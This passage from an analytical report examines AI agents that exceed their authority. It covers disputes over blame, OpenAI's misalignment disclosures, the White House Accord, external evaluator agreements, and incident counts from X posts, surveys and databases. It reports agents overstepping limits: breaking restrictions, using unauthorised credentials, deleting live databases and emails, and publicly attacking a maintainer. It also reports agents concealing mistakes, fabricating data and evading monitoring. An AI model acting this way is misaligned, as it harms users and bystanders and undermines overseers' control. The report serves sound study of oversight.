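Bonta's office answers that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs an identity verification company, likewise blames open-ended goals and a lack of continuous outside checks. This may well be right, but it changes the argument from saying that agents do what people allow to saying that people should have expected them to do more. Anyone who makes the second argument accepts that the agents' behaviour is part of the problem.

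This explanation works even less well for agents that break an explicit instruction. Higgins largely avoids such cases by supposing that OpenAI had not restricted its agents. He infers this from a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned a review of the agents' "use of internet access" but did not say what instructions the agents had. Bonta, who agrees with Higgins about who is to blame, alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions". Ashmore warns in *When AI agents go rogue* that an agent may depart from even a detailed prompt, although he still holds the people who gave it access responsible.

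An analogy from Kanneganti, the technology executive who distinguished information from authority, has the same problem. He told The New Indian Express to imagine an agent sent to clean a house and allowed to enter only by the front door, which is locked. An older system might stop there, a more capable one might look for a spare key, and an even more capable one might try to find another way in. Kanneganti means to show that an agent needs no evil intention to do this, and that the machine "will follow our directions faithfully". But an agent that climbs through a window has broken the instruction about the door to carry out the instruction to clean.

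The critics' best reply is that an instruction is not a technical barrier, and that relying on one is a human choice. Montel says one should never assume a model will obey an instruction to stay away from a network or a sensitive file. The surrounding system should make the forbidden action impossible. Instead of telling its agent not to edit payroll, the invented firm could give it a login that does not open payroll.

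This reply is strong for ordinary deployers. The separate login is an established remedy, and a firm that relies on a sentence in a prompt has chosen the weaker protection. The reply also counts against Higgins, whose easy solution was to tell the agents not to enter private servers. By Montel's standard, that would have been another instruction instead of a barrier.

The reply becomes less informative if critics extend it to every case, because whenever an agent gets past a barrier, someone can say that people chose the wrong barrier, and no incident could ever count against the view. Critics need to show that a competent operator could have known of the weakness and fixed it with reasonable effort, rather than just say that humans are always responsible. AI as Normal Technology makes this kind of argument when it judges that known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

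The party responsible for a harm may also not be the one that caused it. If a delivery van's brakes fail, the delivery firm may have to compensate anyone the van hits, but the manufacturer may have to fix the brakes. Montel likewise divides responsibility between the developer, who answers for how reliably the model follows instructions, and the deployer, who answers for the model's permissions and the environment it runs in. Nandakumara is stricter with deployers and says that the vendor is "never the answer". His rule seems too simple for an agent that breaks a clear instruction, since the deployer cannot retrain the model. The division hardly matters in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test.

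### Whether existing responsibility is enough

These critics and the drift theorists agree that the cause lies in organisations. Neither group's explanation assumes an agent with a will of its own, and both groups would expect more incidents if companies went on as they are. They disagree about how much holding the right people responsible can achieve.

Nandakumara wants each organisation to name the business leader who approved an agent's use and hold that person responsible for the outcome. He says an organisation that cannot name anyone should not have the agent in production. Naming a leader would help where an agent has excessive access because everyone assumed somebody else was checking. It would help much less in a company that has drifted, because the leader would approve the agent in good faith, relying on the same reassuring record as everyone else.

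Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that either accountability or new rules would be enough alone. They suspect that people like the amoral calculator model partly because it is comfortable to blame failures on bad people making bad calculations. Vaughan thinks punishment is appropriate when people cause social harm, but objects that a company can dismiss or fine the person responsible and leave the successor with the same goals, deadlines and poor information. Fines can even increase the competitive pressure that encouraged the breach.

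But not all critics of the term "rogue" think existing law is enough. Higgins wants new regulation, and Montel wants strict liability and security certificates designed for agents. Bonta relies on existing state law, so his lawsuit may show how far that law reaches.

The lawsuit might also show which kind of fault was involved. Vaughan could reject the calculator explanation of Challenger only because the investigation produced an archive of more than 200,000 documents, including records NASA's engineers made while they were deciding. Outsiders have nothing comparable for OpenAI. If its internal records showed that managers weighed a known danger against a release date, Bonta's word "knowingly" would be justified, and heavier penalties might change such decisions. If the records showed that managers believed the test environment was secure, penalties alone would be a poor remedy, because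 the company would also need someone able to tell those managers they were wrong.

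## The case that developers and customers will correct the problem themselves

Like regulators, customers and researchers can tell a company's managers that they are wrong, customers by cancelling contracts and researchers by publishing what the company missed. The most optimistic view is that this pressure is enough to keep unsanctioned actions from becoming normal, and that the voluntary measures AI companies adopted in the autumn of 2026 show it working.

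### Why companies might correct themselves

An agent that damages a customer's business also damages its developer's. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that AI companies forget this. He says models "going rogue is an actual business risk" and that good oversight helps a company last. Developers also have to consider investors. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* links OpenAI's recent openness about incidents to its delayed plan to go public.

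Developers also know their own systems best. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this premise, saying that evaluators understand less about a company's systems than the company does. Anthropic wants to narrow this gap by giving evaluators access, but an opponent of regulation could conclude instead that the people who know most should write the rules.

The argument about customers has no clear proponent, but it follows from how agents work. The deployer gives an agent its accounts and passwords, so it can take them away. If the hypothetical firm stops trusting its invoice agent, it can cancel the agent's email login that afternoon, without waiting for a court ruling or a better model. If many firms did so, developers would lose revenue and have a strong reason to fix the fault.

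Donald Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks are among those who think the industry needs no new laws to make AI safe, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Perhaps the best argument for their position, though it isn't clear that any of them makes it, is that an early rule may lock in the wrong practice. Suppose a legislature had required in 2025 that a person approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic has since replaced approval prompts with a classifier on several plans. The law would have kept everyone using the prompts, whether or not the classifier was safer. But this argument only supports waiting, and it weakens once people know which practices work.

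### Managing an agent like an employee

Some security practitioners would manage agents much as firms already manage people. Shreyans Mehta of Cequence Security, interviewed in the BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue*, imagines an agent that tells customers the balance on their gift cards. Someone could invent card numbers and use the agent to learn which are real. The agent would be working as designed, so Mehta thinks the firm should ask how it would protect itself "from a bad human being". Donnchadh Casey of CalypsoAI adds that a firm should cut off an agent's access when the agent finishes its work, just as it cancels a departing employee's logins.

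Others compare agents to ordinary software, which also fails but which companies have long known how to contain. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, partly agreed, telling Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls but also that its models had improved faster than it expected.

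The comparison with staff works well for controls that restrict access, because a missing login stops both a clerk and an agent, but less well for controls that rely on fear of dismissal. Agents are also harder to supervise, since one model may work for thousands of firms and misread the same instruction in all of them. David Sancho of Trend Micro told the BBC that firms cannot add enough people to keep up with agents' workload, and that he would use another layer of AI to screen agents' inputs and outputs. Developers have begun to sell similar tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but says the service can miss problems.

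A programmer can usually reproduce a bug in ordinary software, correct the faulty line and test the result. An agent may overstep in only a few runs out of many, and no single line of code causes it. A developer can retrain the model, but then has to show that the behaviour has gone and that nothing worse has replaced it. The practitioners' advice is therefore more useful for limiting damage than for removing its cause.

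### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It defines misalignment broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which includes hiding a mistake as well as taking unsanctioned actions. OpenAI had promised the procedure after criticism over an earlier incident. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) says the company kept quiet about that incident for weeks.

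Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose it publicly. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, have no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

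Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, goes through the reports one by one:

- An unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- Another model, during training, wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes.
- A model used exposed credentials without authorisation while looking for earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up.
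- A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Models used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through public websites.

The last four are unsanctioned actions in the sense used here, while the notes are closer to preparation or concealment. The file-sharing case also bears on the dispute over blame, because those agents broke an explicit restriction. Telling agents what not to do, as Higgins suggested OpenAI could have done, would not have helped there.

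OpenAI cautions that these are individual cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs. The reports therefore do not show whether unsanctioned actions are frequent.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven features on which reporting systems differ. One is whether an event must have caused harm, which OpenAI's procedure does not require. The procedure is much weaker on who receives reports and who enforces reporting, because employees report to OpenAI, OpenAI decides what to publish, and no outsider can overrule it. Its deadlines are also loosest for complex cases, where they matter most. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have been handled as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

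### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

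Some layers of this arrangement rely on the same sources of information. A board committee that hears only from its own company's staff would add as little as NASA's senior reviews did. The outside evaluator could change that if it can investigate without relying on what the staff choose to show it.

The accord leaves this largely to each company. It is not a law and sets up no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them, and accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". The accord does not cover companies that did not sign, such as Moonshot AI, which has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, according to The Indian Express.

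### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators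 have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, which conducts narrower reviews of biological risks, needs permission to publish.

METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Its small size is a more obvious limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

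OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* set out the terms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | Access | What it will assess | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
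| METR | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Misaligned behaviour in that run, including any that OpenAI's tests missed. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | OpenAI's description, as thezvi quotes it, covers access and scope but not publication |
| Transluce | Six weeks with selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | The quality and coverage of those tests. A follow-up planned for 2027 would cover how results affect releases | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
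| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Training runs, using tools that examine the inner workings of models | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes, which could make the conclusions hard for others to check. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

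These agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the thing most worth knowing about a company suspected of drift. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, says he asked in his last week there why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

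OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it must balance access against security and confidentiality. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. These are legitimate reasons for limits, but Anthropic faces the same risks and granted much broader access. The two companies made similar pledges, but within about two months their versions were very different, and under a voluntary system nobody could make either company keep to the stronger one.

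In a three-week exercise in July and August, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes their report, published on 22 October. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public received only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

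This is probably the best evidence for self-correction, because OpenAI invited criticism, received it and says it acted on it. It is also evidence against leaving safety to those who know the system best, because two visiting researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring despite knowing far less about it than the company did.

### What customers cannot see or refuse

Customers can punish a developer only for incidents they hear about. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and publishes eight, while a competitor with equal sales has thirty and publishes two. A customer who counts the published reports will choose the competitor, which had three times as many incidents. Developers would then lose sales by disclosing incidents, and those most worried about sales would be the least willing to disclose. Voluntary reporting can still work if customers value candour, but they cannot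 easily tell whether a developer that publishes many reports is unusually candid or has unusually many incidents.

Some of the people an agent harms are not its customers. The hypothetical firm can take away its agent's login, but Hugging Face had never given OpenAI's test agents one, and it had no contract for the tests to cancel because it was not running them. Unless the injured party sues or the story becomes public, the developer may bear little of the loss. This is a serious gap in the commercial argument, because the incidents that worry people most are those in which agents leave the systems their operators control.

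The survey reported by Help Net Security suggests that even paying customers have been slow to use their power. They may become more careful after suffering losses, as buyers of other software have, but learning this way is slow, and expensive if the losses are large.

The companies' record since the summer is better than a cynic would predict. OpenAI has disclosed embarrassing behaviour, paused some training and withheld a release. But much of this followed outside pressure. OpenAI promised its disclosure procedure after others had exposed the wiki incident, and it linked the November agreements to its commitments under the accord. Such pressure fades as news coverage declines, and a developer can then narrow its definition of an incident or decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

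OpenAI says no company can solve this alone. In an August statement quoted by thezvi, it called alignment a challenge "the whole field will need to address", and it presents its disclosure procedure as a step towards industry-wide standards. Common definitions would help customers compare developers and make candour less of a disadvantage, but someone would still have to apply them to companies that prefer silence. Chen seems to accept this, since he told Fried and Sabin that he hopes OpenAI's voluntary reports will inform "shared standards and regulations".

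## How widely agents are deployed, and how often they exceed their authority

Estimating how often agents exceed their authority requires a count of such cases and a measure of how much work the agents did, so individual reports like OpenAI's are not enough. Researchers have begun to collect the counts, but the data on the amount of work comes mostly from surveys of how many organisations use agents, which are a poor substitute.

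### Where agents work and what they can reach

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Scaling meant that they had moved past experiments and pilots in at least one business function. Among smaller organisations the share hardly changed, at 22 per cent.

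One department is enough to put a company among the 40 per cent, so the figure makes agents look more widespread than they are. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 12 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. McKinsey also asked about coding agents separately, and 31 per cent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling them. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Some companies therefore now depend on software that agents helped to write.

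The McKinsey figures also don't distinguish a company with one agent from a company with hundreds. In July 2026 Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's technology, in eight countries. Two-thirds of them estimated that their company ran more than 50 agents, according to Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”*, and 84 per cent said that employees were creating agents faster than the IT department could manage them. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* adds that 9 per cent put the number above 500. These are estimates, and most of the CIOs said their IT departments could not keep up with new agents, so the true numbers may be quite different.

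Less is known about what these agents can access. Salt Security, which sells security software, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro reports that 77 per cent said their agents chain actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team designed in advance. In the Aembit survey, just over half of respondents said agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems.

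Inherited access seems to have mattered in the 13-hour outage at Amazon. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Kiro, the coding tool involved, was working with an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. Amazon had the right rule, but it relied on only engineers having engineers' permissions.

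### 698 incidents from X

Most collections of AI incidents draw on news reports, which favour dramatic stories and leave out incidents such as an agent quietly editing the wrong file. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on users' posts on X instead. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

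They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. But they counted an incident as "scheming-related" if it met either half of that definition, such as when an agent openly ignored an instruction or concealed what it had done.

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed the obviously irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including the text in their screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

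| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an obvious error, or a claim without evidence | Below the cut-off |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | Below the cut-off |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with an innocent explanation less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is open to doubt | 516 |
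| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | Equally strong evidence of behaviour that is more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | The top of the scale | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 only 30. The reported total therefore depends heavily on how well Claude can tell a 4 from a 5.

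To check this, two human experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The researchers then compared nine language models' scores with the experts' combined score, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely, at 0.77.

The comparison overstates how good a judge Claude is relative to the experts, because a combined score is less erratic than either expert's own score and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they report its result.

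A more serious problem is that Claude had to reject so many posts. It passed roughly one in 205. If it wrongly passed just one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. Nobody could detect an error rate that low by checking 52 posts, especially posts chosen to include plenty of real examples. The researchers told Claude to pick the lower score and assume an ordinary error when unsure, which should have reduced mistakes. A human check of a random sample from the 895 would show whether it did.

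### What the incidents were

Many of the incidents are clearly unsanctioned actions. One agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Another was supposed to create a demonstration account with realistic data, but it also gave the account a paid subscription that nobody had requested or paid for. A third, running in a mode that allowed it only to make plans, started a separate agent that had permission to edit files.

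Other incidents involve deception but no excess of authority. For months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, but it did not use any access it lacked permission to use. The rubric also gives lower scores to ordinary errors, including some that are unsanctioned actions, such as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files. The 698 incidents therefore overlap with unsanctioned actions but are not a count of them.

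Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work agents do, since people who work with code usually keep backups and earlier versions. But one coding agent destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' submissions, and a stranger persuaded an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund to hand over about $270,000, far more than he had asked for. The researchers point out that the worst cases are also the hardest to attribute to scheming, because misunderstanding or gullibility would explain them just as well. The cause matters little when measuring how often agents exceed their authority, since the action is unsanctioned either way.

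### Why more reports need not mean a higher rate

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The daily average rose from 2 to 10. Statistical tests showed that a rise this large was very unlikely to be due to chance, but they cannot show what caused it.

Incidents grew much faster than complaints about AI, which is the best evidence in the study that the increase was not just a result of people talking more about misbehaving AI. The researchers compared the incidents with all the posts that passed the first screening, which grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI together with any negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

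What changed could still be how much people used agents. The study has no denominator, meaning no figure for how many tasks agents carried out in either month. The change in the rate is the change in incidents divided by the change in use:

- If use doubled over the period, incidents per use rose about 2.5 times.
- If use tripled, they rose about 1.6 times.
- If use rose 4.9 times, the rate did not change at all.
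- If use rose tenfold, the rate halved.

The comparison with screened posts does not solve this, because those posts include complaints about ordinary chatbots. If many people switched from chatbots, which can only talk, to agents, which can delete things, serious incidents would make up a larger share of complaints even with no change in the agents' reliability.

People did start using new agents during those months. OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, came out in November 2025, so it can't have added much to the first month's count. New versions of the main coding agents followed in December and February. OpenClaw agents appear in several of the incidents that the researchers describe. In one, which Wang and colleagues also describe, a director of alignment at Meta ordered her agent to stop deleting emails from her inbox, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200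 by the time she got to her computer and shut it down.

The total growth in agent use is unknown. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose by about half in a year, but an organisation can multiply its agents' work many times without changing its answer. The figure also leaves out people who run an agent at home, who probably account for many of the posts.

The reports are self-selected too. Somebody has to notice what an agent did, find it worth mentioning, have an account on X and be free to share a screenshot, which bank employees usually are not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. This seems right, since most people who lose a file to an agent presumably do not post about it.

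Under-reporting affects the total more than the trend. If users posted about 1 per cent of incidents in both months, the real number rose from 6,500 to 31,900, a 4.9-fold increase. If they posted about 1 per cent in the first month and 2 per cent in the last, it rose from 6,500 to 15,950, an increase of only about 2.5-fold. Such a change in reporting is plausible, because early users of personal agents tend to be enthusiasts who share what their agents do, and a few widely shared stories can lead others to think similar incidents are worth posting.

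The researchers acknowledge most of this. They list better models, wider use, different reporting habits and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes, and say their method cannot separate them. But the abstract, which many more people will read, leads with the 4.9 figure.

### Three cases from ordinary use

Three of the best-known incidents happened outside developers' tests, to people who were using agents for everyday work or who got in an agent's way.

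In July 2025, a company founder was building software with Replit's coding agent, which had worked well for eight days. He declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted his live database. When asked about the deletion, the model wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". The confession made the story famous, but it explains very little about why the agent did it. A model writes such a statement as it writes any other text, by continuing from what is already in the conversation, and this conversation contained both the freeze and the deletion.

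This is the clearest breach of the three because the operator had forbidden exactly what the agent did, although only through an instruction. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, attention to the case on X forced Replit to update its agent.

In 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It used a credential issued for managing internet domains that could also delete live data.

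Nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion, so it was unsanctioned, but the agent's judgement was only part of the problem. A credential for managing domains should not have been able to delete a database, and backups are of limited use if they can be deleted along with the original. A careless employee with the same credential could have done the same damage, but might have taken long enough for a colleague to object.

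The third case began early in 2026, when an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. This was the only incident to score 8 in the study of posts on X.

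The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this. That makes a deliberate provocation less likely, though outsiders have to take the owner's word that the instructions are complete. It is harder to say what authority the agent exceeded, because the owner had apparently not asked for an attack but had let the agent publish whatever it wrote without review. "Unsanctioned" seems the better description, since no one approved the post and letting someone use a blog is not usually permission to attack strangers on it. But a careful researcher could say that the owner had approved in advance anything the agent might post, and would then count fewer incidents.

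Shambaugh also had no way to protect himself. The founder could have stopped using Replit, and PocketOS could have restricted its credential, but Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with the agent.

### What changes when agents work alone

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether failures like these take a different form when an agent does more on its own. In June 2026 they took 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They searched for agents by product name, tag and title, and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people.

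The incidents involve agents in a broad sense. In 453 of them autonomy was low, meaning a person was involved at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. Only these 242 involve agents in the narrower sense used in this report.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They developed the categories from the incidents, through more than sixteen revisions. Two researchers separately classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, show how common the four kinds that directly concern authority were at each level.

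| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does more than the user asked, or reaches further | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

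Going beyond the request was the most common failure, and it made up the same share of incidents whether or not a person was involved at every step, but the consequences differed. A student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This was offensive, but she could throw the picture away. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking system and could not put the person back.

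The frequency of oversteps matters more when people supervise agents less. An overstep that somebody can catch before it takes effect is a nuisance, and a company could reasonably tolerate a fair number of them. With less supervision, the same number does more damage because fewer are caught in time. A rate that was tolerable for a chatbot may be far too high for an agent with a company's passwords, even if the underlying model has not got worse.

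The table describes reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of how often agents fail. Journalists prefer severe cases and familiar products. The incidents with high autonomy are also mostly recent, so some of the contrast may come from differences between older and newer systems. The search missed relevant records even within the two collections. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had set aside, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230, or a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions should affect the counts more than the categories.

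### What companies say about their own agents

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) was one of several news reports in September 2026 to cite a figure from the Harris Poll survey of CIOs. In that survey, 53 per cent of the British respondents said that an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with 31 per cent of respondents across all eight countries.

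Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing AI, so it benefits if companies worry about agents they cannot control. This may have influenced which questions Harris Poll asked and which answers Dataiku publicised.

The word "rogue" also suggests something more dramatic than what the CIOs described. According to Gulf News, the survey concerned agents that "violated business intent, policy or expectations" while working within their technical limits. An agent that breaks company policy has taken an unsanctioned action, but one that falls short of expectations may only have done its job badly. The phrase about technical limits also seems to exclude agents that get past a barrier, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face.

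Another 48 per cent of CIOs said they had caught the agent before it affected customers, finances, compliance or operations. Including the 31 per cent who reported harm, about 79 per cent had come across such an agent at least once.

The British figure is probably based on a small sample. An earlier survey by the same two companies questioned 600 CIOs, 75 of them British, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the new survey included about as many British CIOs, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 42 to 64 per cent. It would still be above the average, but it might not be "over half".

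The number of agents does not explain the differences between countries either. In the United Arab Emirates, 15 per cent of CIOs said they had more than 500 agents, the largest share of any country, yet only 18 per cent reported harm, the smallest. They may have better controls, since 62 per cent said they had caught the problem in time. They may also be less willing to admit to damage, or less likely to find out about it.

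In Salt Security's survey, just under half of respondents had "confirmed or suspected" that an agent took an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action in the past 12 months. Of these, more than half reported an unauthorised call or transaction to an outside system, and more than four in ten said that an agent had changed or deleted data. Including suspected cases raises the overall figure by an unknown amount. Across the surveys, the share of organisations reporting trouble with an agent is 31, about 50 or 79 per cent, depending on the question.

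### From companies to tasks

All these surveys count companies that have had at least one incident, and that share can be high even when incidents are very rare. Suppose each company has 50 agents that have completed 1,000 tasks each, or 50,000 in total. If each task independently has a probability p of a harmful overstep, the chance that a company has had at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. For this to equal 31 per cent, p has to be about one in 135,000. If the agents have completed only 5,000 tasks in total, p has to be about one in 13,500. The same survey result is therefore consistent with rates that differ tenfold, and estimating the rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents have completed.

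A company that doubles its agents' work every few months will eventually have an incident, even if its agents are very good. If deployment keeps growing, the share of companies that have had an incident will approach 100 per cent, and headlines about that share will be poor evidence of whether agents are getting better or worse.

The claim that unsanctioned actions are becoming normal is unproven if "normal" means frequent relative to use. The evidence from X is consistent with a rate that rose sharply over the winter, stayed level or even fell, and the company surveys don't measure change in the rate. Incidents grew much faster than complaints, which makes a sharp rise a reasonable suspicion, but only a suspicion. There is much better evidence about the absolute number. Agents from several developers have exceeded their authority in ordinary use, reports multiplied within five months, and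 most of the CIOs in a large survey have seen it happen in their own companies. These numbers include only the cases that somebody noticed, and they are already high enough for the kind of habituation that Vaughan described.

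## Whether monitoring notices unsanctioned actions

The number of unsanctioned actions that go unnoticed depends on monitoring, in which people or software record and review what agents do. The knowledge test also depends on monitoring, because a company cannot knowingly tolerate actions it has not detected.

### Logs, reviewers and prompts

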